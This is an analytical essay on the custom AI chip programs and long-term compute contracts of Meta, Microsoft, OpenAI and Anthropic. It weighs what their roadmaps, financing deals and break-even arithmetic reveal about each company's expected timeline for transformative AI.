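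Zuckerberg's plan for spare computing also depends on hardware that can be switched between tasks. GPUs bought to train language models can rank advertisements, but hardware designed for ranking is much less useful for language models, as Meta has found with equipment it bought from others. Ma and colleagues describe a version of Nvidia's GB200 servers that Meta ordered with half the usual number of GPUs per CPU, which suits recommendation. They estimate that it cost 14 percent more to own and run than the standard version, was far worse for language models and wasted billions of dollars. The chips most closely tied to ranking are therefore poor preparation for an early superintelligence, even if they save money in the meantime.

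Their value afterwards is also uncertain. Zuckerberg thinks it extremely likely that, five years from now, billions of people will have a personal AI agent working for them around the clock. If those agents also chose what people bought, ads that catch a person's eye would be worth less, and so would the chips that select them. On Meta's usual schedule, an MTIA 300 installed in 2026 would still be in service in 2031. But if the bank's estimate of the savings is roughly right, Meta will have recovered the cost of designing the chip long before then.

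### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and planned to run its Copilot assistants and OpenAI's models on it. In June 2025, however, The Information reported that engineers used the chip for internal tests and that it powered none of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft had begun designing Maia 100 in 2019, before the chatbot boom, with image processing in mind.

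The same article reported that Microsoft had postponed mass production of its next chip from 2025 to 2026, a delay of at least six months. Engineers had changed the design late, partly to add features OpenAI wanted, and the revised chip was unstable in simulations. Some teams also lost a fifth of their staff. A few days later, The Information reported that Microsoft had scaled back its later designs. One idea was to link two of the delayed chips together for 2027, which would be quicker than designing a new one.

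Microsoft introduced the delayed chip as Maia 200 in January 2026, advertising 30 percent more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. The company installed the first chips near Des Moines, Iowa, and chose Phoenix as the next site. Maia 100 had apparently never done real work, but Microsoft assigned Maia 200 from the start to inference for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and for Copilot. Microsoft's superintelligence team was also to use the chips to generate artificial training data and to improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

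The delay did little visible harm to Microsoft's business, because the company could buy GPUs in the meantime. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said after the launch that Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. The company is also a buyer of OpenAI's own chip. A sponsor with so many alternatives risks little by starting or stopping a chip program.

Microsoft's leaders differ in how they talk about AGI. Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that a company's claim to have reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking." He preferred to watch for economic growth of around 10 percent a year, a test much closer to transformative AI than to AGI, but gave no date for it. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the superintelligence team, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. As with Pichai and Hassabis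 at Google, the chief executive's view is probably the better guide to the company's spending.

Nadella has also been more willing than Zuckerberg to slow down. Early in 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up some data center leases, and the company said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas. Nadella later explained that he had not wanted to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of hardware.

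How a company paces its chip spending relates to when it expects transformative AI. For example, one company might spend $100 now on chips that do 100 units of work a year, while another spends $50 now and $50 a year later, when new chips do twice as much work per dollar.

| | Buys everything now | Spreads its purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Work in year 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Work in year 2 | 100 | 150 |
| Total after 2 years | 200 | 200 |
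| Total after 4 years | 400 | 500 |

The company that buys everything at once is ahead until the end of the second year and behind after that. So a leader who thought the next two years would settle the race should buy early, as Zuckerberg recommends, and one who expected a longer contest should hold back, as Nadella did. This makes Microsoft's pause better evidence of a long horizon than its chip program is. But the pause was partial and brief, and Microsoft was soon short of capacity and spending heavily again.

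Microsoft also says it has passed much of the risk on to customers. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in January 2026 that customers had already contracted for many of its GPUs for most of their useful lives. Whether Microsoft recovers that spending depends on whether the customers can pay, so the spending is little evidence of what Microsoft itself expects.

### What a roadmap is worth

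Meta gave up its first chip about two years after starting it. It gave up another chip, Olympus, within about three months of buying the company whose technology the chip was meant to use. Microsoft redrew its plans less than two years after announcing Maia 100, and Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training computer in 2025. Sponsors change these plans so often that the later years of any roadmap deserve less weight. If a sponsor has a one in four chance each year of abandoning or reshaping its plan, a four-year roadmap has a 32 percent chance of surviving intact, and the sponsor will complete about two years of it on average before changing course.

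Ma and colleagues report that some of Meta's suppliers now prefer to work on Amazon's or Google's designs because Meta has cancelled so many of its own. A sponsor with that reputation may have to offer firmer contracts, which would be better evidence of what it expects.

The cancellations and delays are also weak evidence that either company expects AGI soon. Meta stopped Olympus because the design was too difficult, and Microsoft was late because it kept changing the design and losing engineers. Neither company is known to have changed its schedule because it changed its mind about when AGI would come.

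Despite its failures, Meta has been designing accelerators for six years, and Microsoft followed a chip it hardly used with one that serves its main products. Molla, in *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*, notes that Tan had assured Broadcom's investors that the relationship with Meta was getting stronger, and the April agreement was consistent with that. Individual designs are easy to abandon, but both companies still seem to want their own chips. That persistence is somewhat better evidence of long-term plans than any roadmap, though the chip programs cost little compared with what either company spends on hardware.

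## OpenAI's chip project with Broadcom

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a more precise date than any of the four companies above has set. It also plans to keep installing custom chips until the end of 2029, 21 months later. Unlike Google or Microsoft, it has no profitable older business to pay for them, so it depends heavily on other companies' money.

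### Three years to a first chip

OpenAI began planning its own chip around the end of 2023. By October 2024 it had about 20 designers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Reuters & Bloomberg* (2024). Their leaders, Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, had built TPUs at Google, and the team had spent months working with Broadcom on a chip for inference. By then, OpenAI had set aside chief executive Sam Altman's more ambitious factory plans.

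On October 13, 2025, after about 18 months of joint work, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips. Under the plan, OpenAI designs the chips and the systems around them, and Broadcom helps develop them, supplies the networking and deploys the racks (OpenAI, 2025). The companies planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

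The companies unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and partly credited its own AI models. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the first hiring in the middle of 2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both figures can be right. If OpenAI's nine months ended in November 2025, they began in about February of that year, when the team had already existed for more than six months. The first racks are due at the end of 2026, about three years after the first plans, which is at the slow end of the usual range.

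Jalapeño is for inference only. Ho told Axios (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026) that OpenAI would still need Nvidia and AMD, and that it needed too many of its own chips to imagine selling any. The design divides the cores and the memory into slices so that each core reads mostly from nearby memory, which saves time and power. Shan and colleagues watched the chip run open models from other developers, including DeepSeek R1, and consider it a general inference chip. They say press coverage is wrong when it describes the chip as specialized for OpenAI's models, as it often does. The chip could therefore be useful to another owner, but only one with the right software.

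### Late 2026 or late 2027

Reports differ on when Jalapeño will arrive in volume. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* put the chip's arrival in 2027 at the earliest. A month later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* gave late 2026 for large-scale deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI promised only an "initial deployment" by the end of 2026, and in August it told Axios that it would have a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. According to Shan and colleagues, production will rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. The first racks should therefore arrive in late 2026, with large volumes following in late 2027.

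In its September 2026 report on the quarter that ended August 2, Broadcom said it had begun shipping Jalapeño. On August 25, Shan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would have only engineering samples for some time, so the early shipments were probably samples. A revised version, which does about 25 percent more work per watt, was still in the factory in August, and OpenAI would have good reason to wait for it before ordering in volume.

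Memory orders fit the same schedule. Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits (100 million gigabytes) of fast memory in the second half of 2026. Jalapeño's memory speed suggests six memory stacks per chip. At 36 gigabytes a stack, the order would be enough for about 460,000 chips. A pair of racks holding 128 chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 460,000 chips would need nearly 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI will not have close to that many chips running in 2026, but a company preparing to run them in 2027 would want to have the memory beforehand.

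Hock Tan of Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. CRN reported that he expects more than 5 gigawatts after that from Jalapeño and its successor. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) dates those 5 gigawatts to 2028. If both forecasts hold, OpenAI will have about 6.3 of its 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and will have to install the other 3.7 in 2029.

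### How much of the plan is binding

When the companies announced the 10 gigawatts, they had signed a term sheet for the racks, a document that sets out the main points of a deal and usually leaves the binding contract for later. By June 2026 part of the plan was firmer. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes "a contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, within the larger agreement. He did not say whether OpenAI would have to pay for the chips if it no longer wanted them. On the same call he said more plainly that Broadcom had already received Meta's order for its first gigawatt.

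| Part of the plan | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | Term sheet in October 2025; Tan now calls it an agreement |
| Deployment in 2027 | 1.3 gigawatts | Contractual, according to Tan; penalties unknown |
| Deployment in 2028 | More than 5 gigawatts | Tan's forecast |
| Second and third chips | Undisclosed | In development |

The firm part of the project is 1.3 gigawatts, or 13 percent of the 10-gigawatt total. An analyst on the June call recalled that Tan had put Broadcom's revenue at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Broadcom would receive $19.5 billion to $26 billion for the firm part and $150 billion to $200 billion for the whole project.

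OpenAI also has some freedom to change partners for later chips. In September 2026, Yang of Reuters quoted Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, on "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation chips. Kim gave no details, and Samsung told TechSpot that it could not confirm information about customers. Samsung makes memory and runs a foundry, so it could be supplying parts, manufacturing the processor or helping to design it. Ehsan points out that only a design role would threaten Broadcom, which is already developing OpenAI's third-generation chip. A second partner would make it easier for OpenAI to leave Broadcom, which gives the later years of the plan even less weight as a commitment.

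### The $18 billion problem

OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia and AMD involved investment or stock. Fortune (2025) reported that the Broadcom deal involved neither, and that OpenAI declined to say how it would finance the chips. The Information reported in May 2026 that the companies had announced the deal without working out how OpenAI would pay, which explains why OpenAI had declined to answer.

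The first phase would cost about $18 billion. Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft committed to buying about 40 percent of the chips, or $7.2 billion worth. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI* cites a person involved in the talks, who said this commitment would give Broadcom confidence that it would get its money back. Microsoft had not agreed. It preferred its standard data centers, which can hold many kinds of hardware, while OpenAI wanted buildings designed around its own chip. Meta learned from its first MTIA chip how expensive it can be to plan buildings around a chip that fails, and a cautious buyer in Microsoft's position would resist for the same reason.

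Sachin Katti, an OpenAI manager, told colleagues in an internal message that depending on Microsoft was "financially unattractive" and would hold the company back in the long term. OpenAI would go ahead anyway for the strategic benefits, and the arrangement would cover only the first chip. The Decoder links the trouble to OpenAI being a private company. Lenders had also struggled to value OpenAI shares that SoftBank offered as security for a loan, and SoftBank reportedly had to cut the loan from $10 billion to $6 billion.

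Microsoft seems to have dropped at least some of its reluctance. At the June unveiling, Tan named it among the partners whose data centers would use the chips, and The Decoder wrote that it was expected to buy 40 percent of them. Neither statement confirms a signed order, since a company can host chips without buying them and the purchase was only expected.

Broadcom meanwhile looked for other lenders. Apollo (2026) announced its joint financing platform with Broadcom on June 9, and on the June call Tan said that developers such as OpenAI "otherwise might have difficulty getting access" to Broadcom's technology. In October, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom had begun preliminary talks about borrowing to pay for OpenAI's chips. 龙, in *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化*, puts the amount at about $30 billion and notes that no formal process had started. This amount is two thirds more than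 the first phase was supposed to cost. At $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 1.5 to 2 gigawatts, so the loans may also be meant to cover some of the 2028 chips.

### Who loses if demand fails

Suppose lenders provide the whole $30 billion and OpenAI repays it in equal parts over five years. After two years, demand for AI collapses and OpenAI stops paying, with $18 billion still owed. The lenders take the chips and sell them for $6 billion, which leaves a loss of $12 billion. Broadcom bears that loss if it has guaranteed the debt, and otherwise the lenders do. Microsoft would bear a separate loss on any chips it had bought for itself.

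Broadcom's condition in May suggests that it did not want to be in this position. But it accepted some of the risk in the first deal on its financing platform, which was for Anthropic. Campbell and Pau report in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that Broadcom provided a key financial backstop. The terms for OpenAI could be similar, or the lenders could demand more from OpenAI because Broadcom has already promised so much elsewhere.

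Borrowing for chips would add little to OpenAI's own losses if the company failed. Stocktwits puts its expected cash burn through 2029 at more than $200 billion, so it needs very fast growth whether or not it makes a chip. Without that growth, shareholders would probably lose most of their money anyway, and another $18 billion of unpaid debt would fall mainly on creditors. If the growth did come, OpenAI would own cheap hardware. It therefore has reason to borrow even if it thinks failure is quite likely, which makes its willingness to borrow poor evidence of what it expects. Lenders who could lose their money have more reason to consider how long the chips will stay valuable, though a guarantee from Broadcom would let them focus less on that and more on whether Broadcom could repay them.

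### Recovering the cost of development

The first phase is large enough to test the break-even rule. If the same work would cost 25 percent more on rival hardware, or $22.5 billion instead of $18 billion, OpenAI and its partners would save $4.5 billion. If Jalapeño cost $1 billion to develop, which is above the high estimates for a leading-edge chip, the savings would cover that cost after 22 percent of the first phase.

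How soon OpenAI recovers the $1 billion depends on how quickly deliveries rise. If it receives 5, 10, 25 and 60 percent of the chips in the four quarters of 2027, it recovers the money near the end of July, eight months before its date for an automated researcher. A design that pays for itself so early is not evidence of whether OpenAI believes in that date.

Tan claims a larger advantage. In June he told reporters that Jalapeño was as good as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or Google's TPUs, according to Fortune (2026). By September he said it outperformed Blackwell, matched Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin on OpenAI's work and ran frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. The table applies several possible advantages to the $18 billion.

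| Cost of the same work on rival hardware | Saving | Share of first phase needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion (no difference) | None | Never recovered |
| $19 billion (5.6 percent more) | $1 billion | All of it |
| $22.5 billion (25 percent more) | $4.5 billion | 22 percent |
| $36 billion (twice as much, as Tan claims) | $18 billion | 6 percent |

In the best outside test, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Vera Rubin produced almost the same amount of text per dollar of total cost, a result close to the top row. Tan may have meant the older Blackwell when he spoke of half the cost, but a company choosing hardware for late 2027 would compare Jalapeño with Rubin or something newer.

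The test also put Jalapeño at a disadvantage because only Nvidia's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of each word by a factor of three to five. Jalapeño matched Rubin without it, so if OpenAI can get even a fraction of the benefit, the 25 percent advantage is achievable and Tan's claim is plausible.

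These results call for caution because OpenAI supplied the numbers, although the testers watched runs in OpenAI's laboratory. The test used single questions of fixed length, which are easier to prepare for than a coding agent's long sessions. Nvidia's software for Rubin was also immature and will improve. An advantage of 25 percent seems a reasonable middle estimate, but an advantage of 100 percent would need to be confirmed on real workloads.

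Financing costs reduce the saving. Suppose lenders charge OpenAI four percentage points more for loans to buy an untried chip than for loans to buy Nvidia GPUs, which they could resell more easily. On $18 billion repaid evenly over five years, the average debt is $9 billion, so the extra interest would be $1.8 billion, or 40 percent of the $4.5 billion saving. The project would still save $1.7 billion after development costs, but the extra interest makes Katti's complaint about the terms easier to understand.

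Better use of electricity may be worth more to OpenAI than a lower chip price. According to Shan and colleagues, the supply of power to its data centers limits the company more than its budget does, and Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Rubin. If that advantage were 20 percent, the extra work from 1.3 gigawatts would be worth $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion a year, at Dylan Patel's estimate of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. OpenAI would then recover the development cost within five months of having all the chips running, even if they were no cheaper than Nvidia's.

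### An automated researcher by March 2028

In late October 2025, two weeks after the Broadcom announcement, Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

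Altman also said in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He called the term AGI not very useful in 2025, although OpenAI's charter still defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An automated researcher would not meet that definition and would be even further from transformative AI, but it could bring both closer by speeding up research.

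OpenAI would do almost all of the project's computing after March 2028. If Tan's forecasts hold and the 2027 deliveries arrive as in the example above, OpenAI would have about 2.6 gigawatts installed by the end of that month, about a quarter of the planned 10 gigawatts. If each chip runs for five years, the full 10 gigawatts would provide 50 gigawatt-years of computing, with less than 1 gigawatt-year, or under 2 percent, coming before the milestone. Even for the 1.3 gigawatts under contract, only about a tenth of the computing would come before the milestone.

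So OpenAI cannot both believe in its date and expect an automated researcher to make these chips worthless. It could believe in the date if it expected the chips to keep enough of their earning power. For example, a chip might cost 100, earn 40 a year for five years and go into service six months before the milestone. With a 10 percent discount rate and a milestone certain to arrive on time, the chip would pay for itself if it kept 58 percent of its earning power afterwards. But Altman isn't certain. If OpenAI sees a 50 percent chance of meeting the goal on time, and otherwise expects no such milestone during the chip's life, the chip would need to keep only 17 percent.

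### Customers or researchers

OpenAI may want the chips so that it can serve its customers more cheaply through 2029. The company had more than 800 million weekly users when it announced the project, and it says the design draws on the systems behind ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer services. Tan attributes the demand he sees to companies and consumers buying the output of a few large AI developers. In that case, OpenAI would want the chips even if its automated researcher were ten years late. Katti's "strategic upside" could simply mean depending less on Nvidia.

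The plan is still optimistic. Patel estimates that 10 gigawatts of computing costs $100 billion to $150 billion a year. Jalapeño may be cheaper, but OpenAI would need customers to pay roughly that much for the output of these chips alone. A company that expected AI to improve only slowly would have trouble justifying the last 5 gigawatts.

Alternatively, OpenAI may want the hardware for the period after the milestone. An automated researcher is a trained model in use, so it runs on inference chips. OpenAI could run as many copies as its hardware allowed, and each would need more computing power for its experiments. Shan and colleagues mention interest inside OpenAI in coordinating a million simultaneous attempts by a model. A company planning for that in 2028 would want a lot of inference hardware in 2028 and 2029, when Tan expects to deliver most of it. Jalapeño could also generate the attempts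 that models learn from in reinforcement learning, though it would not help train new models from scratch.

The chip's design is equally consistent with both explanations. Many operators divide their hardware into one pool for processing requests and another for generating answers. OpenAI decided against this because the mix of work changes too much during the day. It can therefore switch the same racks between customers who need fast answers and large batches of background work, and it can wait until 2028 to choose between serving customers and running automated researchers.

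Tan has made statements that support both views. In October 2025 he called the collaboration a pivotal moment "in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence," and in June 2026 a commitment to the infrastructure for "the next decade of AI." Because he sells the chips, he would welcome buyers who hold either view.

Customer demand is enough to explain why OpenAI contracted for 1.3 gigawatts. The full 10-gigawatt plan makes more sense if OpenAI also takes seriously its goal of having automated researchers by March 2028, because by 2029 they could use any capacity that customers did not. A weaker explanation is that the plan runs to 2029 because OpenAI privately doubts it will meet the March 2028 goal. Altman announced that goal within weeks of the chip plan, so he presumably saw no conflict between them, and most of the 10 gigawatts can still be revised if the goal slips or is met early.

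### Whether AI-assisted design shortens the wait

If AI can help design a chip in nine months, a sponsor may no longer have to look years ahead when starting one. The speed of the Jalapeño project is some evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but not the proof that Shan and colleagues take it to be. Google's first TPU took only 15 months without AI help, and veterans of the TPU program led OpenAI's team. Although that TPU was a much simpler chip, the comparison shows that a small, experienced group can be fast for other reasons.

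AI's measured contributions to the hardware are modest. OpenAI says that AI assistance reduced the area of Jalapeño's matrix-multiplying circuits by 10 percent and the area of another type of arithmetic circuit by 8 percent. With smaller circuits, a chip can hold more of them or be made more cheaply. These figures don't measure how many months the models saved.

Manufacturing also limits how soon a new chip can be deployed. Jalapeño needed about 13 months from tape-out to its first planned deployment and will need about two years to reach large volumes. If OpenAI started another chip in January 2027 and again took nine months to design it, the first racks would go into service around the end of October 2028 on the same schedule, and large volumes would follow in the autumn of 2029. If better AI cut the design time to three months, the first racks would still arrive around the end of April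 2028, a month after the date for the automated researcher. Faster design can do little to shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory or the time it takes to get memory, buildings and loans.

AI may save more time on software. Immature software held back Amazon's Trainium chips for years. OpenAI used Codex to write much of the low-level code for Jalapeño, and had several large models running well within three months of receiving the first silicon. In one period of less than two weeks, the team more than doubled the chip's output at some settings. Software delays after the chips arrive cost more than delays during development, because the sponsor has already paid for the hardware. If $18 billion of chips that should earn 40 percent of their cost each year sat idle for six months, the owner would lose $3.6 billion. Six more months of interest on $1 billion of development spending, at 10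 percent a year, would cost $50 million.

Competitors can also use faster design, which can make a sponsor's existing chips obsolete sooner. The chip that costs 100 and earns 40 a year is worth 157 if it stays competitive for five years, but only 104 if earlier successors make it uneconomic after three years, and 73 if they do so after two. AI-assisted design lets a sponsor start later and guess less about future models, but it may also require the sponsor to recover the price of each chip sooner. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom suits those conditions fairly well because it sets a target in gigawatts and leaves open which chips will supply most of that capacity. If an automated researcher arrives in March 2028, it could still help design some of the chips that OpenAI installs at the end of 2029.

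## Anthropic's rented chips and its talks about a chip of its own

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given some of the earliest dates for powerful AI of any head of a large AI company. Until 2026 Anthropic had no known plans for its own chip, so critics could not cite a chip program's long payback period as evidence against his dates. But it rents other companies' chips, in some cases under contracts that last seven to ten years and are harder to abandon than a chip design.

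### Amodei's dates

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what he calls powerful AI, a model more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and running as millions of copies. He compared it to a country of geniuses in a data center and wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

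Amodei gave a fuller forecast in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His hunch was still that powerful AI would arrive in "2026, maybe 2027," though he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. He was 90 percent confident that it would arrive within ten years. He expected revenue to take longer, because large companies need time to approve new software, secure it and reorganize around it. In his slowest plausible case, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, rising to trillions by 2030.

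Anthropic later told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for faster AI progress, which gives little reason to think it has delayed its expected dates. At the end of 2026, its stated timeline is about a year, with a margin that extends to 2029.

### Contracts that outlast the forecast

Anthropic has announced three large blocks of custom chip capacity. The first, from October 2025, is about 1 gigawatt of TPUs for 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the first block, in a filing reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also agreed that month to take up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon, according to InterCapital. The three blocks total up to 9.5 gigawatts, close to the 10 gigawatts in OpenAI's plan with Broadcom.

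Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, is more useful than gigawatt figures for showing how long Anthropic has to keep paying. The table combines Zinner's (2026) description of the October original, in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, with Sean's (2026) description of the November 2 amendment, in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

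| Supplier | Period | Length | Amount | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud hosting | April 2026 to July 2033 | 7.3 years | At least $121.3 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | 10 years | At least $110.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 years | At least $44.9 billion | Breach, or capacity not delivered |
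| Google and others, further TPUs | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Up to 4 years of deliveries | Estimated $125–150 billion | Amount depends on delivery and deployment |
| SpaceXAI, Nvidia chips | Into 2029 | About 3 years | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. These commitments are much firmer than Meta's or Microsoft's roadmaps, and they run well past Amodei's forecast. If Anthropic pays the three minimums evenly, about $221 billion of the $276 billion, or 80 percent, falls due after 2027.

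By November 10, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of this falls due after 2030. The payments due in the last years may be for building leases, since few chips would still be worth running by then. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers.

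These contracts do not conflict with Amodei's dates for powerful AI. He expects powerful AI to bring in trillions of dollars, and Anthropic would need computing to earn its share, so in the model of value after transformative AI, he expects k to be high. Signing the contracts would be reckless if Anthropic instead believed that powerful AI would make computing worthless.

The obligations don't confirm his dates either, because a company that expected a few more good years of ordinary growth could reasonably take them on. They average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 72% to cover the obligations, and by more to cover staff and other costs as well.

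The agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, are much easier to leave. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, probably in December 2026. It can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. If it gave notice on both as early as possible, it would owe at most about $22 billion from December onward, or 18 percent of the headline amount. A company that feared its computing capacity would soon lose value would want all its contracts on such terms, though suppliers would probably charge more for them.

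### The AI XPV Platform

The financing platform that Broadcom set up with Apollo and Blackstone in June 2026 is called the AI XPV Platform. It is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips through 2028. The first deal is worth $35 billion and provides more than 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. The announcement does not explain the structure, but Epoch AI and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describe most of it:

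1. Investors lend money to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal. Apollo leads the lending, in partnership with Blackstone.
2. The vehicle buys TPU systems.
3. The vehicle leases the systems to Anthropic, which puts them in data centers run by Fluidstack, a cloud company.
4. Anthropic pays rent, and the vehicle uses it to repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom supports the value of the senior notes, the part of the debt that the vehicle repays first.

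Before the deal closed, Augment listed about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. Suppose the A notes are senior, Anthropic stops paying before the vehicle has repaid anything, and the chips sell for $20 billion. The senior lenders, who are owed $31 billion, take all of it. If Broadcom's support covers the rest of the senior debt, Broadcom pays $11 billion and the B noteholders lose their whole $4.5 billion. Broadcom's support is conditional, so the senior lenders could lose some of the $11 billion.

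Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic defer rent on chips by accepting up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and left the note unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The agreement refers to a lease from Broadcom itself, and outsiders can't easily tell how that lease fits with the vehicle's lease because Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts.

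Google carries some of the risk too. Epoch AI reports that five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centers, with support from Google if Fluidstack stops paying rent. According to Zinner, Google also bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps tied to computing capacity.

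Suppliers and lenders would bear much of the loss if demand collapsed, as with OpenAI's planned loans, so a contract's length is weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects. Broadcom and Google also profit from selling the equipment, so they might accept risks that an ordinary lender would refuse.

Most of the platform is still a plan. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, and the first deal covers 5 percent of that. The total could be lower, because the first $35 billion pays for somewhat more than 1 gigawatt.

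### Being wrong by a year

Amodei is not buying far more computing because he is uncertain when the revenue will come. He told Patel that a company has to reserve data centers a year or two before it needs them, and that misjudging the timing of its revenue by a year could ruin it.

Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. At that pace, revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion a year of computing, to start then. But Amodei said that if revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

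An example shows how confident a company would have to be to make the larger order. In a simplified case Amodei gave, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The example uses the same ratio, so each dollar of computing supports up to $1.50 of revenue, and it leaves out other costs. The company in the example has revenue of $10 billion a year and must now order the computing it will use in two years. By then, yearly demand could be $1 trillion if it grows tenfold each year, $250 billion if it grows fivefold each year, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth is delayed by a year. The table gives the yearly profit or loss for three orders.

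| Computing ordered per year | Demand of $1 trillion | Demand of $250 billion | Demand of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $667 billion | +$333 billion | −$417 billion | −$567 billion |
| $167 billion | +$83 billion | +$83 billion | −$67 billion |
| $67 billion | +$33 billion | +$33 billion | +$33 billion |

If the two lower levels of demand are equally likely, the largest order earns more on average than the middle one only if the company puts the chance of $1 trillion in demand above two thirds. A chief executive who was 60 percent sure of that demand should still order only a quarter of the computing needed to meet it.

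Anthropic also has to be able to survive its mistakes. By Sean's count, it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September 2026, enough to cover a loss of $67 billion but not one of $417 billion. So the middle order looks better still, even to someone who expects powerful AI very soon.

Patel objected that an AI company could use spare computing for its own research, or let its AI workers start businesses. Suppose computing that customers don't use is worth half its price to the company when used this way. The largest order is then the best choice if the chance of $1 trillion in demand is above one half, instead of two thirds. The objection weakens Amodei's argument, but the company could still go bankrupt, because it must pay for the computing before its research earns money. Amodei also doubted that $1 trillion a year of computing would bring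 much more progress than $300 billion. When Patel pointed out that a competitor might buy the larger amount, Amodei conceded that the competitor would gain something but said it might go bankrupt first.

He also answered that the industry as a whole was already building on the scale Patel had in mind. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the amount added would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, those 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

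### How the argument fared in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was 47 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. One more quarter of such growth would bring quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $100 billion a year, which is the figure on the tenfold path. By this rough test, the optimistic case that Amodei was afraid to rely on may well have come true, at least for the first of the two years.

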